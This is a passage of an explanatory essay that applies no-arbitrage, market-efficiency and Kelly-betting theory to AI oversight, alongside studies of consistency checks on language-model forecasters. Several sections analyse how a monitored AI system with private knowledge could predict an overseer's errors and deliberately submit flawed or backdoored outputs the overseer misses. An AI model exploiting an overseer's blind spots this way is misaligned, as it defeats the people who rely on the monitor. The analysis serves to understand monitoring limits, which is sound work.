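Schachermayer's simplest example shows how far Q can be from a forecast. A stock costs 1 today and tomorrow will be worth either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its expected value is 1.25, but investors may well refuse to pay that much for a risky asset. The price of 1 allows no arbitrage, and the matching Q gives the good outcome a probability of 1/3. An option to buy the stock tomorrow for 1 will be worth 1 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, or 0.5 on average, but its only arbitrage-free price is 1/3. Two thirds of a share, bought partly with a loan of 1/3, costs 1/3 up front and pays exactly what the option pays, so anyone could sell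 the option at 0.5, buy the shares with the loan and keep 1/6. Given the stock's price, no-arbitrage therefore forces the option's price to be a predictably wrong forecast of its payoff.

### Why continuous time needs more

In continuous time there are infinitely many trades, and the separation argument can fail. Suppose there is one outcome h and infinitely many others, t₁, t₂ and so on. Trade n costs nothing, gains 1 in h and loses 1/n in tₙ. No finite combination of these trades is an arbitrage, because the only way to avoid losses in the t outcomes is to sell trades, and every sale loses in h. But Q does not exist, because it would have to make every trade fair. Then tₙ would be n times as probable as h for every n, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

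These trades come arbitrarily close to an arbitrage, since the possible gain stays at 1 while the largest possible loss shrinks to zero. In 1981 Kreps proposed a stronger condition, "no free lunch", which also excludes limits of trades, but it uses a notion of limit that Schachermayer calls difficult to interpret economically. In 1994 Schachermayer and Freddy Delbaen introduced "no free lunch with vanishing risk", which excludes sequences like the one above. They proved that for a very general class of price processes this condition holds exactly when a suitable Q exists. They also limited each trader's credit, since a trader with unlimited credit could keep doubling the bet after each loss until one won. An overseer that scores a finite list of claims needs only the finite theorem.

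### Dutch books

Bruno de Finetti had proved a similar result about beliefs in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who believes a claim and its negation each to degree 0.51, and so would pay $1.02 for two bets that together pay exactly $1.

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) states de Finetti's theorem that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities if and only if those probabilities fit into some full probability distribution. Probabilities that fit are called coherent. Philosophers usually split this equivalence into the Dutch book theorem, that incoherent probabilities are open to a Dutch book, and its converse, that coherent ones are not. The converse means, as Andrews notes, that if a forecaster's answers pass an audit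 for coherence, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational.

No-arbitrage is slightly stricter than coherence. If a forecaster gives probability 0 to a candidate who might win, a trader can take that contract for free. This is an arbitrage but not a Dutch book, because the forecaster loses only if the candidate wins. The fundamental theorem therefore requires Q to give every possible outcome a positive probability. Schachermayer's survey *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* credits the logicians John Kemeny and Abner Shimony with the stricter version for bets, well before finance took it up.

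### What a consistent overseer may not know

Now suppose each of the three candidates' contracts costs one third. There is no arbitrage, because the prices form a probability distribution. A trader who rightly gives the first candidate a 0.9 chance can buy that contract for 0.33 and expect a profit of about 0.57. The trader might still lose the 0.33, and no combination of trades removes that risk.

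The same prices would be free of arbitrage whether the candidate's real chance were 0.9 or 0.01, because the theorem uses the real probabilities only to determine which outcomes are possible. An overseer can therefore be perfectly consistent without knowing how likely any outcome is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster.

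An informed party gets an arbitrage from otherwise consistent prices only if it knows that some seemingly possible event is impossible. A trader who knows that the third candidate has secretly withdrawn can sell that contract for 0.33 without risk. In general, the party has an arbitrage when no Q on the outcomes it hasn't ruled out gives the same prices. Robert Jarrow and Martin Larsson later made no-arbitrage relative to an information set one part of a test for market efficiency.

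A bet that is almost certain to profit is not an arbitrage if it can still lose. In the earlier example, the overseer gives every claim a probability of 0.6, and the system can pick out 500 claims that each have an 80% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, buying all 500 contracts costs 300 and pays 400 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The system loses only if the payment falls more than eleven standard deviations below average, but this is possible because all 500 claims could be false. By contrast, a system that has built a string with a one-way function knows for certain whether the string is good, so an overseer that scores the string 0.5 does offer it an arbitrage.

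The finance literature does not discuss overseers, but it seems to follow that no-arbitrage does not guarantee even the first of the three requirements, which is that the system cannot predict the overseer's errors on average.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Real prices do not always meet even this weak condition. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, users trade "yes" and "no" contracts on future events, and many of its markets cover several rival outcomes, like the three candidates. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) studied the markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Recorded prices implied an arbitrage at least once in 7,051 of 17,218 yes-or-no questions and in 662 of 1,578 markets with several outcomes. The study estimated that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage, including $2.0 million for a single account.

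They also searched for contradictions between separate markets, such as one on who wins a state and another on the winning margin. A language model compared 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election and classified 1,576 as dependent. After an automatic check and a manual review, only 13 pairs remained, and traders had made about $95,000 from them. Almost all the estimated profit therefore came from contradictions that anyone could find by adding up the prices in one market.

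The total probably greatly overstates riskless profit. Saguillo and colleagues inferred prices from completed trades, and they treated all of a user's trades within about an hour as one operation when estimating profits. Someone who buys "yes" at 0.40 and "no" at 0.50 half an hour later has locked in a gain of 0.10, but could have lost money if the price had moved the other way in between.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a stricter test, counting a profit only if the trader bought a full set of contracts within ten minutes, or used Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds of buying the contracts for it. They found $291,424 in profits over the same twelve months. They left out the "yes" and "no" pairs, which had supplied about $10.6 million of the earlier total, because Polymarket runs both contracts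 from a single order book. In a week of data with 308 million messages, the two sides mirrored each other except for 20 isolated glitches. The stricter figure is about 1% of the remaining $29 million. Cheng, Yang and Zou, in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), found 7 usable episodes within single markets in 75 million snapshots of 3,042 basketball markets.

Prices also satisfy the condition more closely when traders can easily collect the profit. Polymarket's conversion tool immediately turns a set of "no" contracts into cash and "yes" contracts, but it does not work in reverse, so a trader who buys a full set of underpriced "yes" contracts has to wait until the event is decided. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 36 episodes of mispricing in the direction the tool supports and 2,098 in the other direction.

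### Testing AI forecasters without the answers

Nobody trades against the probabilities that a language model states, so an auditor has to look for the arbitrage that a trader would exploit. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, which makes this kind of audit attractive for questions about the distant future and for forecasters that are better than any available judge. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds such an audit around ten logical rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both.

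For each rule they generated 500 sets of related questions, 200 from prediction-market questions and 300 from news articles. They put every question to the model separately and computed the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. The trader bets with a market maker whose logarithmic pricing rule penalises contradictions more heavily near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation add up to 0.1 too much and allow a profit of 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 too little and allow 0.057. They counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. On the prediction-market questions, o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the checks that asked the same question in different words.

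Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the forecasters' Brier scores, so a positive number means that forecasters with more contradictions tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
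| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ten checks together did only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test, so much of the correlation may reflect that stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, as the paper acknowledges. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise instead of betting, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues also note that a forecaster can pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50% to everything. Removing the arbitrage under one or two rules made a model's forecasts more consistent under those rules, but did not reliably make them more consistent under the others or more accurate.

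Andrews and Sarkar test all the logical relations among a set of events at once, using a linear program (a standard optimisation method) to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. By the theory of linear programs, this profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the three-candidate example, the profit is 0.2 on three contracts, or 0.067 each, and lowering every price by that amount makes the prices coherent.

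They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. It was still the most coherent model, and someone betting against it could guarantee an average profit of only 0.002 per unit staked. For the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, the figure was 0.199, about a hundred times as much. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

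In GPT-OSS-120B's answers, 95% of the contradictions were identical in all five repetitions, so they were not mainly random. Irrelevant remarks, even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, made the answers less coherent. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

An auditor cannot extend this test to everything a model might say. A set of n yes-or-no claims can have up to 2ⁿ outcomes, and Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking the set for coherence is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But an auditor can feasibly check every group of claims up to a small fixed size.

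Dragonevskiy also trained small language models against a simulated trader. Training reduced the trader's guaranteed profit from negation bets about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training objective prevented this in the smaller models without lowering their accuracy on the task. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent but was also almost completely confident on most questions, which Dragonevskiy attributes partly to "confident degeneration".

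Removing a contradiction improves forecasts, but only by a limited amount. If you lower the candidates' prices from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, their total squared error falls by 0.013 whoever wins. Before the change it was 0.50 if the first candidate won and 0.90 if the third did, so most of the error remains. Only the total is guaranteed to improve, and if the first candidate wins, the forecast for that candidate has become worse.

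Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured this limit on 1,587 forecasting questions. GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, made the initial forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each one. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them also removed every contradiction, but raised the Brier score by 4.0%. The best method was a small model trained to read the forecaster's written reasoning on all the related questions and revise the probabilities. It left some contradictions, reducing the measures of inconsistency by 82–90%, but lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on the evidence and arguments it contained.

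## Market efficiency relative to an information set

Prices can be free of arbitrage even if nobody in the market knows how likely any outcome is. Economists call prices efficient when those prices also reflect what people know, so a claim of efficiency is incomplete unless it specifies whose knowledge the prices reflect.

### From Samuelson's proof to Fama's definition

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed that speculation should be a fair game, in which a speculator's expected profit is zero. Economists overlooked his work for about sixty years. Paul Samuelson then derived a similar property from an assumption about prices, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, 1965, reprinted in 2015). Suppose that the price at time t is the best forecast of some later payment X,

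P_t = E[X | F_t],

where F_t is the information set at time t. Tomorrow's price will be a forecast from tomorrow's larger information set. Today's forecast is the average of all the forecasts that people might make tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities, so

E[P_{t+1} | F_t] = P_t.

A price with this property is called a martingale. It can move a great deal, but only in response to news. If traders had reason today to expect a higher price tomorrow, they would also forecast a higher payment, and today's price would already be higher.

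Changes in a martingale are uncorrelated with earlier changes but need not be independent of them. For example, traders may know that a court will rule tomorrow and expect a large price move without knowing its direction. Earlier economists had often described stock prices as a random walk, in which every change is independent of the last and has the same distribution. In *My Life in Finance*, Fama credits Samuelson and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot with showing that market efficiency does not require a random walk.

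Samuelson's proof is not evidence that real prices behave this way, because it assumes that the price is the best forecast. Campbell (2014) notes in *Empirical Asset Pricing* that Samuelson repeatedly said he did not intend to apply the result to models of market equilibrium.

Eugene Fama took that step. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and admitted that this was too general to test. His more exact version is

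E[P_{t+1} | F_t] = (1 + r_t) P_t,

where r_t is the return that investors require, given F_t, for waiting and for bearing risk. If they require nothing, this is Samuelson's martingale. A trading rule that uses only F_t then cannot beat the required return on average, however it divides the money among stocks. But the equation has content only if some theory supplies r_t. If r_t is simply whatever return people can expect, every price satisfies it.

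Fama sorted the existing tests by the information set they used, building on a distinction that Harry Roberts had suggested.

| Form of efficiency | Information set | Fama's verdict in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | No important evidence against it |
| Semi-strong | All public information, such as earnings reports and stock splits | No important evidence against it |
| Strong | Everything that anyone knows, including company insiders | Limited evidence against it |

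Fama did not expect the strong form to be literally true, and used the three levels to find out where efficiency breaks down. He also noted that a market is efficient if trading and information are free and everyone agrees on what the information implies, but that none of these conditions is necessary. For example, investors can disagree without making the market inefficient, as long as none of them consistently uses the information to estimate value more accurately than the market price.

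The economist Burton Malkiel, quoted in lecture notes by Franzoni (2026), defined a market as efficient with respect to an information set if revealing that information to everyone in the market would not change prices.

In Michael Jensen's 1978 version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would cost more than it earned. Fama called this version more sensible in *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (Fama, 1991), a sequel to his review. He wrote that the extreme version, which ignores these costs, must be false because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had already built a paradox on this point. Fama kept the extreme version as a benchmark so that he would not have to decide which costs are reasonable.

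None of these economists wrote about overseers, but Jensen's version of efficiency looks too lenient a standard for them. A trader who finds a price 0.1% too low may lose more than that in commission, but a system that finds an output the overseer rates slightly too highly can usually submit it with no such loss.

### The joint hypothesis problem

The previous section described a stock that costs 1 and will be worth 2 or 0.5 with equal probability. A buyer can expect a profit of 25%. That profit may come from a predictable error in the price, or it may be what investors reasonably demand for the risk. To decide, an economist needs a model of how much return investors should reasonably demand for each kind of risk. If actual returns differ from the model's, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong, and the economist cannot tell which from the data.

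Every test of market efficiency is also a test of a pricing model, which Fama named the joint hypothesis problem. In 1991 he concluded that efficiency "per se is not testable". In an interview, Walker's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he explained that you need a view of what the price should be before you can say that it reflects all the information.

A formula that Campbell gives shows why prices alone cannot settle the matter. Let q(s) be the price of a contract that pays 1 in outcome s, and let π(s) be the outcome's real probability. For any investor j who trades freely,

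q(s)/π(s) = [π_j(s)/π(s)] × [m_j(s)],

where π_j(s) is the probability that the investor believes, and m_j(s) is how much an extra dollar in that outcome is worth to the investor compared with a dollar today. In the stock example, the contract for the good outcome costs 1/3 and the contract for the bad one costs 2/3, so the left-hand side is 2/3 for the good outcome and 4/3 for the bad one. Perhaps investors know that the odds are even, but a dollar is worth twice as much to them in the bad outcome, when they are poorer. Or perhaps they don't mind risk at all, and wrongly believe that the good outcome has a probability of only 1/3. The prices are the same in both cases.

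The problem matters less over short periods. If investors require 10% a year, they require only about 0.04% per trading day, so almost any model of required returns is adequate for judging how a price moves in the days after an announcement. If the price keeps drifting by several percent, risk is an unlikely explanation. Fama therefore regarded such event studies as the most direct evidence on efficiency. The problem is severe over longer periods. By some estimates, up to 40% of the variance of stock returns over two to ten years is predictable, and economists could not agree on whether investors were being irrational or the required return was changing.

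Tests on short-run returns can also miss large pricing errors, as Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers argued in the 1980s. Suppose a stock is 20% above its true value and the gap shrinks by 1% each day. The expected fall tomorrow is only about 0.2%, which ordinary daily movements would easily hide. Someone who tested whether yesterday's price change predicts today's would find almost no correlation.

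The joint hypothesis problem can also arise for an overseer, even though its score does not have to include a reward for bearing risk. The proper score is the output's expected value, but developers often cannot observe that value and have to compare the score with a later judgement, such as a longer review by experts. If the two differ predictably, either the overseer or the experts may be wrong. This parallel is an inference, as the finance papers concern only prices.

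### A definition without a pricing model

*The Meaning of Market Efficiency* (Robert Jarrow and Martin Larsson, 2012) defines efficiency without choosing a particular pricing model. A market is efficient with respect to an information set if its prices could be equilibrium prices in some economy where all investors have that information, meaning that their buying and selling would balance at those prices.

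They proved that a market is efficient in this sense exactly when it satisfies two conditions, both relative to the same information set:

1. There is no free lunch with vanishing risk, the continuous-time version of no-arbitrage.
2. There is no dominated security, meaning an asset that pays no more than some other set of trades with the same initial cost, and sometimes pays less.

Together, the conditions hold exactly when there is a distribution Q, with the same possible outcomes as the real probabilities, under which each price, discounted for interest, is a martingale. This extends the fundamental theorem by making the information set explicit.

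In a market with finitely many dates and outcomes, where people trade freely, the second condition, that no asset is dominated, adds nothing to the first. A trader could make an arbitrage by selling a dominated asset and using the proceeds to buy the better set of trades. In continuous time, a trader who sells an overpriced asset may face unlimited losses before its price falls, and credit limits rule out such trades. A dominated asset can therefore persist even when there is no free lunch.

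Q is enough for an equilibrium because we can construct an economy of investors who believe Q and care only about their expected wealth. Every asset looks fairly priced to them, so they are content to hold whatever assets exist. Conversely, an equilibrium cannot contain a free lunch, because investors would want unlimited amounts of it, or a dominated asset, because nobody would willingly hold it.

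Jarrow and Larsson claimed that their theorem allows tests of efficiency that avoid the joint hypothesis problem. If a tester finds an arbitrage or a dominated security, no equilibrium could have produced the prices, so the market is inefficient whichever pricing model is assumed.

This answers Fama well when the market fails the test, but poorly when it passes. The stock that costs 1 passes because a suitable Q exists, whether investors dislike risk or have misjudged the odds. The long-run predictability that troubled Fama would not count against efficiency either, unless somebody could turn it into a riskless profit. Jarrow and Larsson require only that some conceivable investors would have accepted the prices, which is much weaker than Fama's requirement that prices properly reflect information.

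The theorem also depends on free trading. Jarrow and Larsson (2014), in *Informational Efficiency under Short Sale Constraints*, studied markets in which nobody can sell an asset they do not own. In these markets, equilibrium guarantees only that some distribution exists under which prices stay level or fall on average, so an asset can be overpriced even under that distribution.

### Adding and removing information

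The Jarrow-Larsson definition lets us hold prices fixed and change the information set, which makes it the closest formal match to an overseer facing a system that has more information. Suppose a stock costs 100 and makes two moves, each up or down 10 with equal probability, and the interest rate is zero.

| First move | Second move | Price after first move | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 110 | 120 |
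| Up | Down | 110 | 100 |
| Down | Up | 90 | 100 |
| Down | Down | 90 | 80 |

The public sees only the prices. Whether the current price is 100, 110 or 90, it equals the average of the two possible next prices, so the market is efficient with respect to the public's information.

An insider learns at the start whether the two moves will be in the same direction. Suppose they will be. The final price is then 120 or 80 with equal probability, which still averages 100, so the opening price is fair to the insider too. But if the price rises to 110, the insider knows that it will reach 120, and buys. If the price falls to 90, the insider sells, and buys back at 80. The insider makes a riskless 10 either way. No Q can make these prices fair to the insider, because 110 can only be followed by 120. An auditor who checked only the opening price against the insider's expectations would find no error.

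Malkiel's thought experiment gives the same result. If everyone learned the insider's fact at the start, the opening price would stay at 100, but if the first move were up, the price would go straight to 120 instead of 110.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start whether the moves will match. If they will, the price jumps from 100 to 120 or 80 and stays there. If not, it stays at 100. These prices are fair both to people who know the fact and to someone who sees only the prices. Jarrow and Larsson proved in general that a market stays efficient when we remove information, provided that traders still see the prices, but may not when we add it. As with any efficient estimate, errors that cancel within each group of cases still cancel when the groups merge, though here Q supplies the probabilities. A strong-form efficient market is therefore also efficient in the semi-strong and weak forms.

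A single piece of inside information can break efficiency. *The Existence of Dominating Local Martingale Measures* (2011) considers a complete market, in which traders can construct a bet on any event that the public will eventually observe. An insider who knows in advance whether one uncertain event will happen can then make a riskless profit, like the trader who knew that a candidate had withdrawn.

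The result is very different if the insider's tip about whether the moves will match is right only 75% of the time. After a rise to 110 and a tip that the moves will match, the insider expects a final price of 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 100 = 115, a profit of 5 per share. But the insider may lose 10, so the trade is not an arbitrage. A suitable Q also exists. It treats the tip as pure noise, gives every combination of tip and price moves a positive probability, and makes every price fair. By the Jarrow-Larsson theorem, the market is therefore efficient relative to this insider, even though the insider can predict the direction of the price's errors.

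Grigorian and Jarrow (2023), in *Enlargement of Filtrations*, describe a similar contrast in continuous time. Someone who knows exactly where a randomly moving price will end sees it drift towards that value at a rate equal to the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. At the final date, the price fully reveals what that person knew. If the person knows the final value only with some random error, the price never fully reveals their information, and a technical condition still holds at the final date that would fail there under exact knowledge.

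The framework treats information correctly for oversight, but its notion of profit is too strict. Jarrow and Larsson did not apply their result to overseers, but if we do, an overseer could pass their test relative to a monitored system and still make errors that the system predicts 75% of the time.

Information can also be spread among many people. Grigorian and Jarrow (2025), in *Differential Beliefs in Financial Markets Under Information Constraints*, model a price that depends on a weighted combination of traders' beliefs. Such a market may be inefficient relative to the traders' pooled information, even if each trader has only a small part of it. As the traders learn more, the price converges to the one that would exist if they all knew everything. But the convergence theorem assumes that each trader's information grows until it includes everything, so it does not show that a price can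 reflect the traders' combined information when no single trader has all of it.

### Measuring an edge in bits

The Jarrow-Larsson theorem only classifies markets as efficient or inefficient. John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) provides a way to measure how much an informed party can gain from an edge. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still offering even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles the money each time.

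Suppose instead that the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but it is a terrible plan. With q = 0.75, ten such bets multiply expected wealth by about 58, yet the gambler has a 94% chance of being broke. Kelly's gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth on each game. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

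G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), so the best fraction is f = q − p. At this fraction,

G = 1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p.

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, the number of bits by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. An even-money game starts with one bit of uncertainty. A signal that is right 75% of the time leaves about 0.81 bits, so it supplies about 0.19 bits. The gambler stakes half of current wealth. In a typical run of four bets, three wins and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.69, so wealth doubles about every 5.3 bets. The insider with the 75% tip is in the same position after the stock's first move, when the public regards a rise of 10 and a fall of 10 as equally likely.

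| Signal is right | Best stake | Bits per bet | Bets needed to double wealth | Payout per dollar at which the edge disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | about 3,500 | $1.96 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 138 | $1.82 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 | 5.3 | $1.33 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 1.9 | $1.11 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | $1.00 |

The last column gives what a winning dollar returns, including the stake. Fair odds return $2. If a racetrack keeps part of the money and returns $1.90, a 51% signal is worthless, but a 55% signal still has some value. In Jensen's sense, this market would be efficient relative to the 51% signal.

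Kelly also considered odds that do not match the real probabilities. A gambler who knows those probabilities can then profit even without a wire. As long as the track takes no cut, the wire adds its mutual information to the growth rate whatever the odds are. The gambler's best strategy is also the same for any odds, which is to bet on each outcome in proportion to its probability given the signal.

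*The Shannon Information of Filtrations and the Additional Logarithmic Utility of Insiders* (Ankirchner, Dereich and Imkeller, 2006) extended the result to an insider who can trade continuously. The insider maximises the average logarithm of final wealth, as Kelly's rule does, and trades too little to move the price. If the market is complete and the insider learns one extra fact at the start, the gain in average log wealth equals the mutual information between that fact and the entire path of prices. For example, learning whether a stock will rise above some level during the year adds at most one bit to average log wealth, equivalent to one doubling of wealth, however the stock moves.

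A report of the final value may be worth little if it contains random error. If the value and the error are normally distributed and have equal variance, the report is worth half a bit, which multiplies wealth by about 1.4. Halving the error's standard deviation raises the report's worth to about 1.2 bits. As the error shrinks to zero, the report's worth grows without limit.

### Why bits do not measure harm

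Kelly warned against using bits as a general measure of value. A signal's value usually depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which the probabilities alone do not determine. Gambling is an exception because the gambler can reinvest the winnings, so gains multiply over time.

Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. At even money, a signal that is right 75% of the time earns him an average of 50 cents a week, and one that is right 51% of the time earns 2 cents, a ratio of 25 to 1. Measured in bits, the ratio is about 650 to 1. Even among investors who reinvest, bits measure a signal's value only for those who maximise log wealth. Ankirchner and colleagues note that other attitudes to risk lead to other measures of information.

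Monitored systems seem closer to Kelly's gambler who can bet only one dollar a week than to the one who reinvests his winnings, because a high reward for one output does not usually let a system stake more on the next. The harm also depends on what the overseer gets wrong. One bit of private knowledge might tell a system whether the overseer has missed a spelling mistake or whether it has missed a backdoor, which can do more harm.

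Very few bits can also be dangerous. Suppose the overseer misses a serious flaw in one output in a million, and only the system can tell which outputs have it. For outputs drawn at random, this knowledge amounts to about 0.00002 bits per output, because almost none of them have the flaw. But a system that chooses its own outputs could submit a flawed one every time.

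## Efficiency relative to computing power

Two parties can have the same data and still differ in what they work out from it. A short formula determines every digit of π, but someone without the time to run it can only assign a 10% chance to the 87,653rd digit being a 7. Definitions of efficiency based on information sets don't capture this difference, so several researchers have defined efficiency relative to computing power.

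### Traders with limited memory

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to resources S, such as time or memory, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. So a market can be efficient for a day trader but not for a hedge fund with more computers.

When the limited resource is memory, the market is modeled as a pattern of daily returns that repeats forever. A trader with memory m sees only the last m returns and predicts whether the next one will be positive or negative, or makes no prediction. A correct prediction gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The market is efficient for memory m if no such trader has a positive expected gain.

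For every m, there is a market that is efficient for memory m but not for memory m + 1. For m = 2, suppose that in each block of four returns, the first three are +1 or −1 at random and the fourth is their product. A trader who remembers only two returns can't predict anything, because the sign of the product also depends on the third. A trader who remembers three can predict every fourth return by multiplying them. On the other days, this rule is right half the time, so it breaks even on average.

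Trading also changes the market. In the model, trading subtracts each prediction from the return, so a correct prediction moves the return towards zero and a wrong one moves it away. Suppose the pattern is −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. After seeing −1 and then 1, a trader with memory 2 does best to predict a fall, which is right two times out of three. The third time, the return is 2, and the trade pushes it up to 3. Such errors can grow into a bubble. In one simulation, a random pattern of 20 returns became a bubble after 16 rounds of optimal trading with memory 3.

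Traders with short memories can even create profits for traders with longer ones. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market in which a long-memory trader can gain 2 per repetition. The trader gains nothing from two stretches of the market that look the same to it but call for opposite predictions. A short-memory trader then trades on a pattern near the start of one stretch, which changes a return there from size 30 to 29. It cannot see the longer pattern near the start of the other stretch, so the return there stays at 30. The long-memory trader can now tell the stretches apart, and gains 4 per repetition. If another long-memory trader had gone first, it would have changed both returns, and the gain would have stayed at 2.

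The example is contrived, and in the model traders take turns and pay no trading costs. Hasanhodzic and colleagues do not discuss overseers, but if developers corrected an overseer only where a weak auditor found errors, the corrections might similarly give a stronger system a new cue.

### Sequences that look random to a weak machine

*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) compares types of machine instead of amounts of memory. They range in power from the finite-state machine, whose memory stays the same size however much data it reads, to the Turing machine, a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. A market is efficient relative to a type of machine if no machine of that type can grow its winnings without limit by betting on the returns.

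The sequence 123456789101112131415…, which lists the whole numbers in order, shows how much these standards can differ. Every block of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence, so a finite-state gambler cannot make money from it at any steady rate. But a short program can predict every digit. An overseer's errors could likewise look random to every auditor with a fixed amount of memory and still be completely predictable.

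Weinberger thinks that real markets are not even finite-state efficient, because simple trading rules still earn money. But the opportunities are shrinking. When he joined the bank HSBC in 1992, one trader's full-time job was to find sets of three exchange rates that were inconsistent with one another. Some months later the bank reassigned the trader, because its computers had become too slow for these trades to be regularly profitable.

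Weinberger measures what a trader gets out of market data as "pragmatic information", the number of bits by which a message changes the probabilities behind the receiver's decision. A message that the receiver cannot decode has no pragmatic information. This explains how investors with the same public data can get such different results. His example is the Medallion Fund, which averaged 39.9% a year after fees from 1989 to 2022.

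### Does market efficiency require P = NP?

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of such problems. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems that are not in P.

Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that markets can reflect all the information in past prices only if the belief that P ≠ NP is wrong. He imagines investors who search old data for a profitable strategy, which is a rule that uses the last t price moves to decide whether to buy or stay out. With one asset this is easy. For each possible run of t moves, the investor checks what happened next and buys after the runs that were followed by a rise on average.

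The search is harder with several assets and a fixed budget. Buying after each run has a cost and a return, and the investor must choose a set of runs whose total cost fits the budget and whose total return exceeds a threshold. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Maymin concludes that if P ≠ NP, the search will eventually require more computing power than all investors have together, and profitable patterns will remain in the data.

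For the other direction, he describes how to use an efficient market to solve a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to determine whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", all hold. Each variable becomes a security, and the example condition becomes an order to buy A, buy B or sell C, in which filling one part cancels the other two. If someone could profit by filling all the orders, a trader in an efficient market should work out how.

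The argument has several weak points:

- The number of past price moves that investors look at has to grow with the data. If it stays fixed, so does the number of possible runs, and the problem stops getting harder.
- The knapsack problem is hard only if you need the exact optimum. Standard methods quickly get within 1% of it. Maymin replies that approximation matters little in finance, because any remaining profitable strategy is valuable. But investors who have already captured 99% of the profit leave little behind.
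- Exchanges did not offer the three-way orders that he needs. Even if they did, traders could fill one order to buy A and another to sell A, although a variable cannot be both true and false.
- Efficient prices reflect what is known about each asset's value. It does not follow that traders will solve a puzzle hidden in a stranger's orders.

Maymin's data are also limited. He predicts that more patterns go unexploited when there is more data to search, and tests this with a strategy of buying stocks that rose over the previous six months and selling those that fell. The strategy returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the database grew from 125,000 monthly records to 1.75 million. Three periods are too few to separate the effect of more data from the effects of everything else that changed.

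A pattern can be easy to check but hard to find, so a pricing error can last for years even though anyone could confirm it in minutes once they were shown it.

### Predicting the order book

Weinberger objects that Maymin ignores the order book, an exchange's list of unfilled orders to buy and sell. He proves that predicting exactly what will happen to these orders is an even harder problem.

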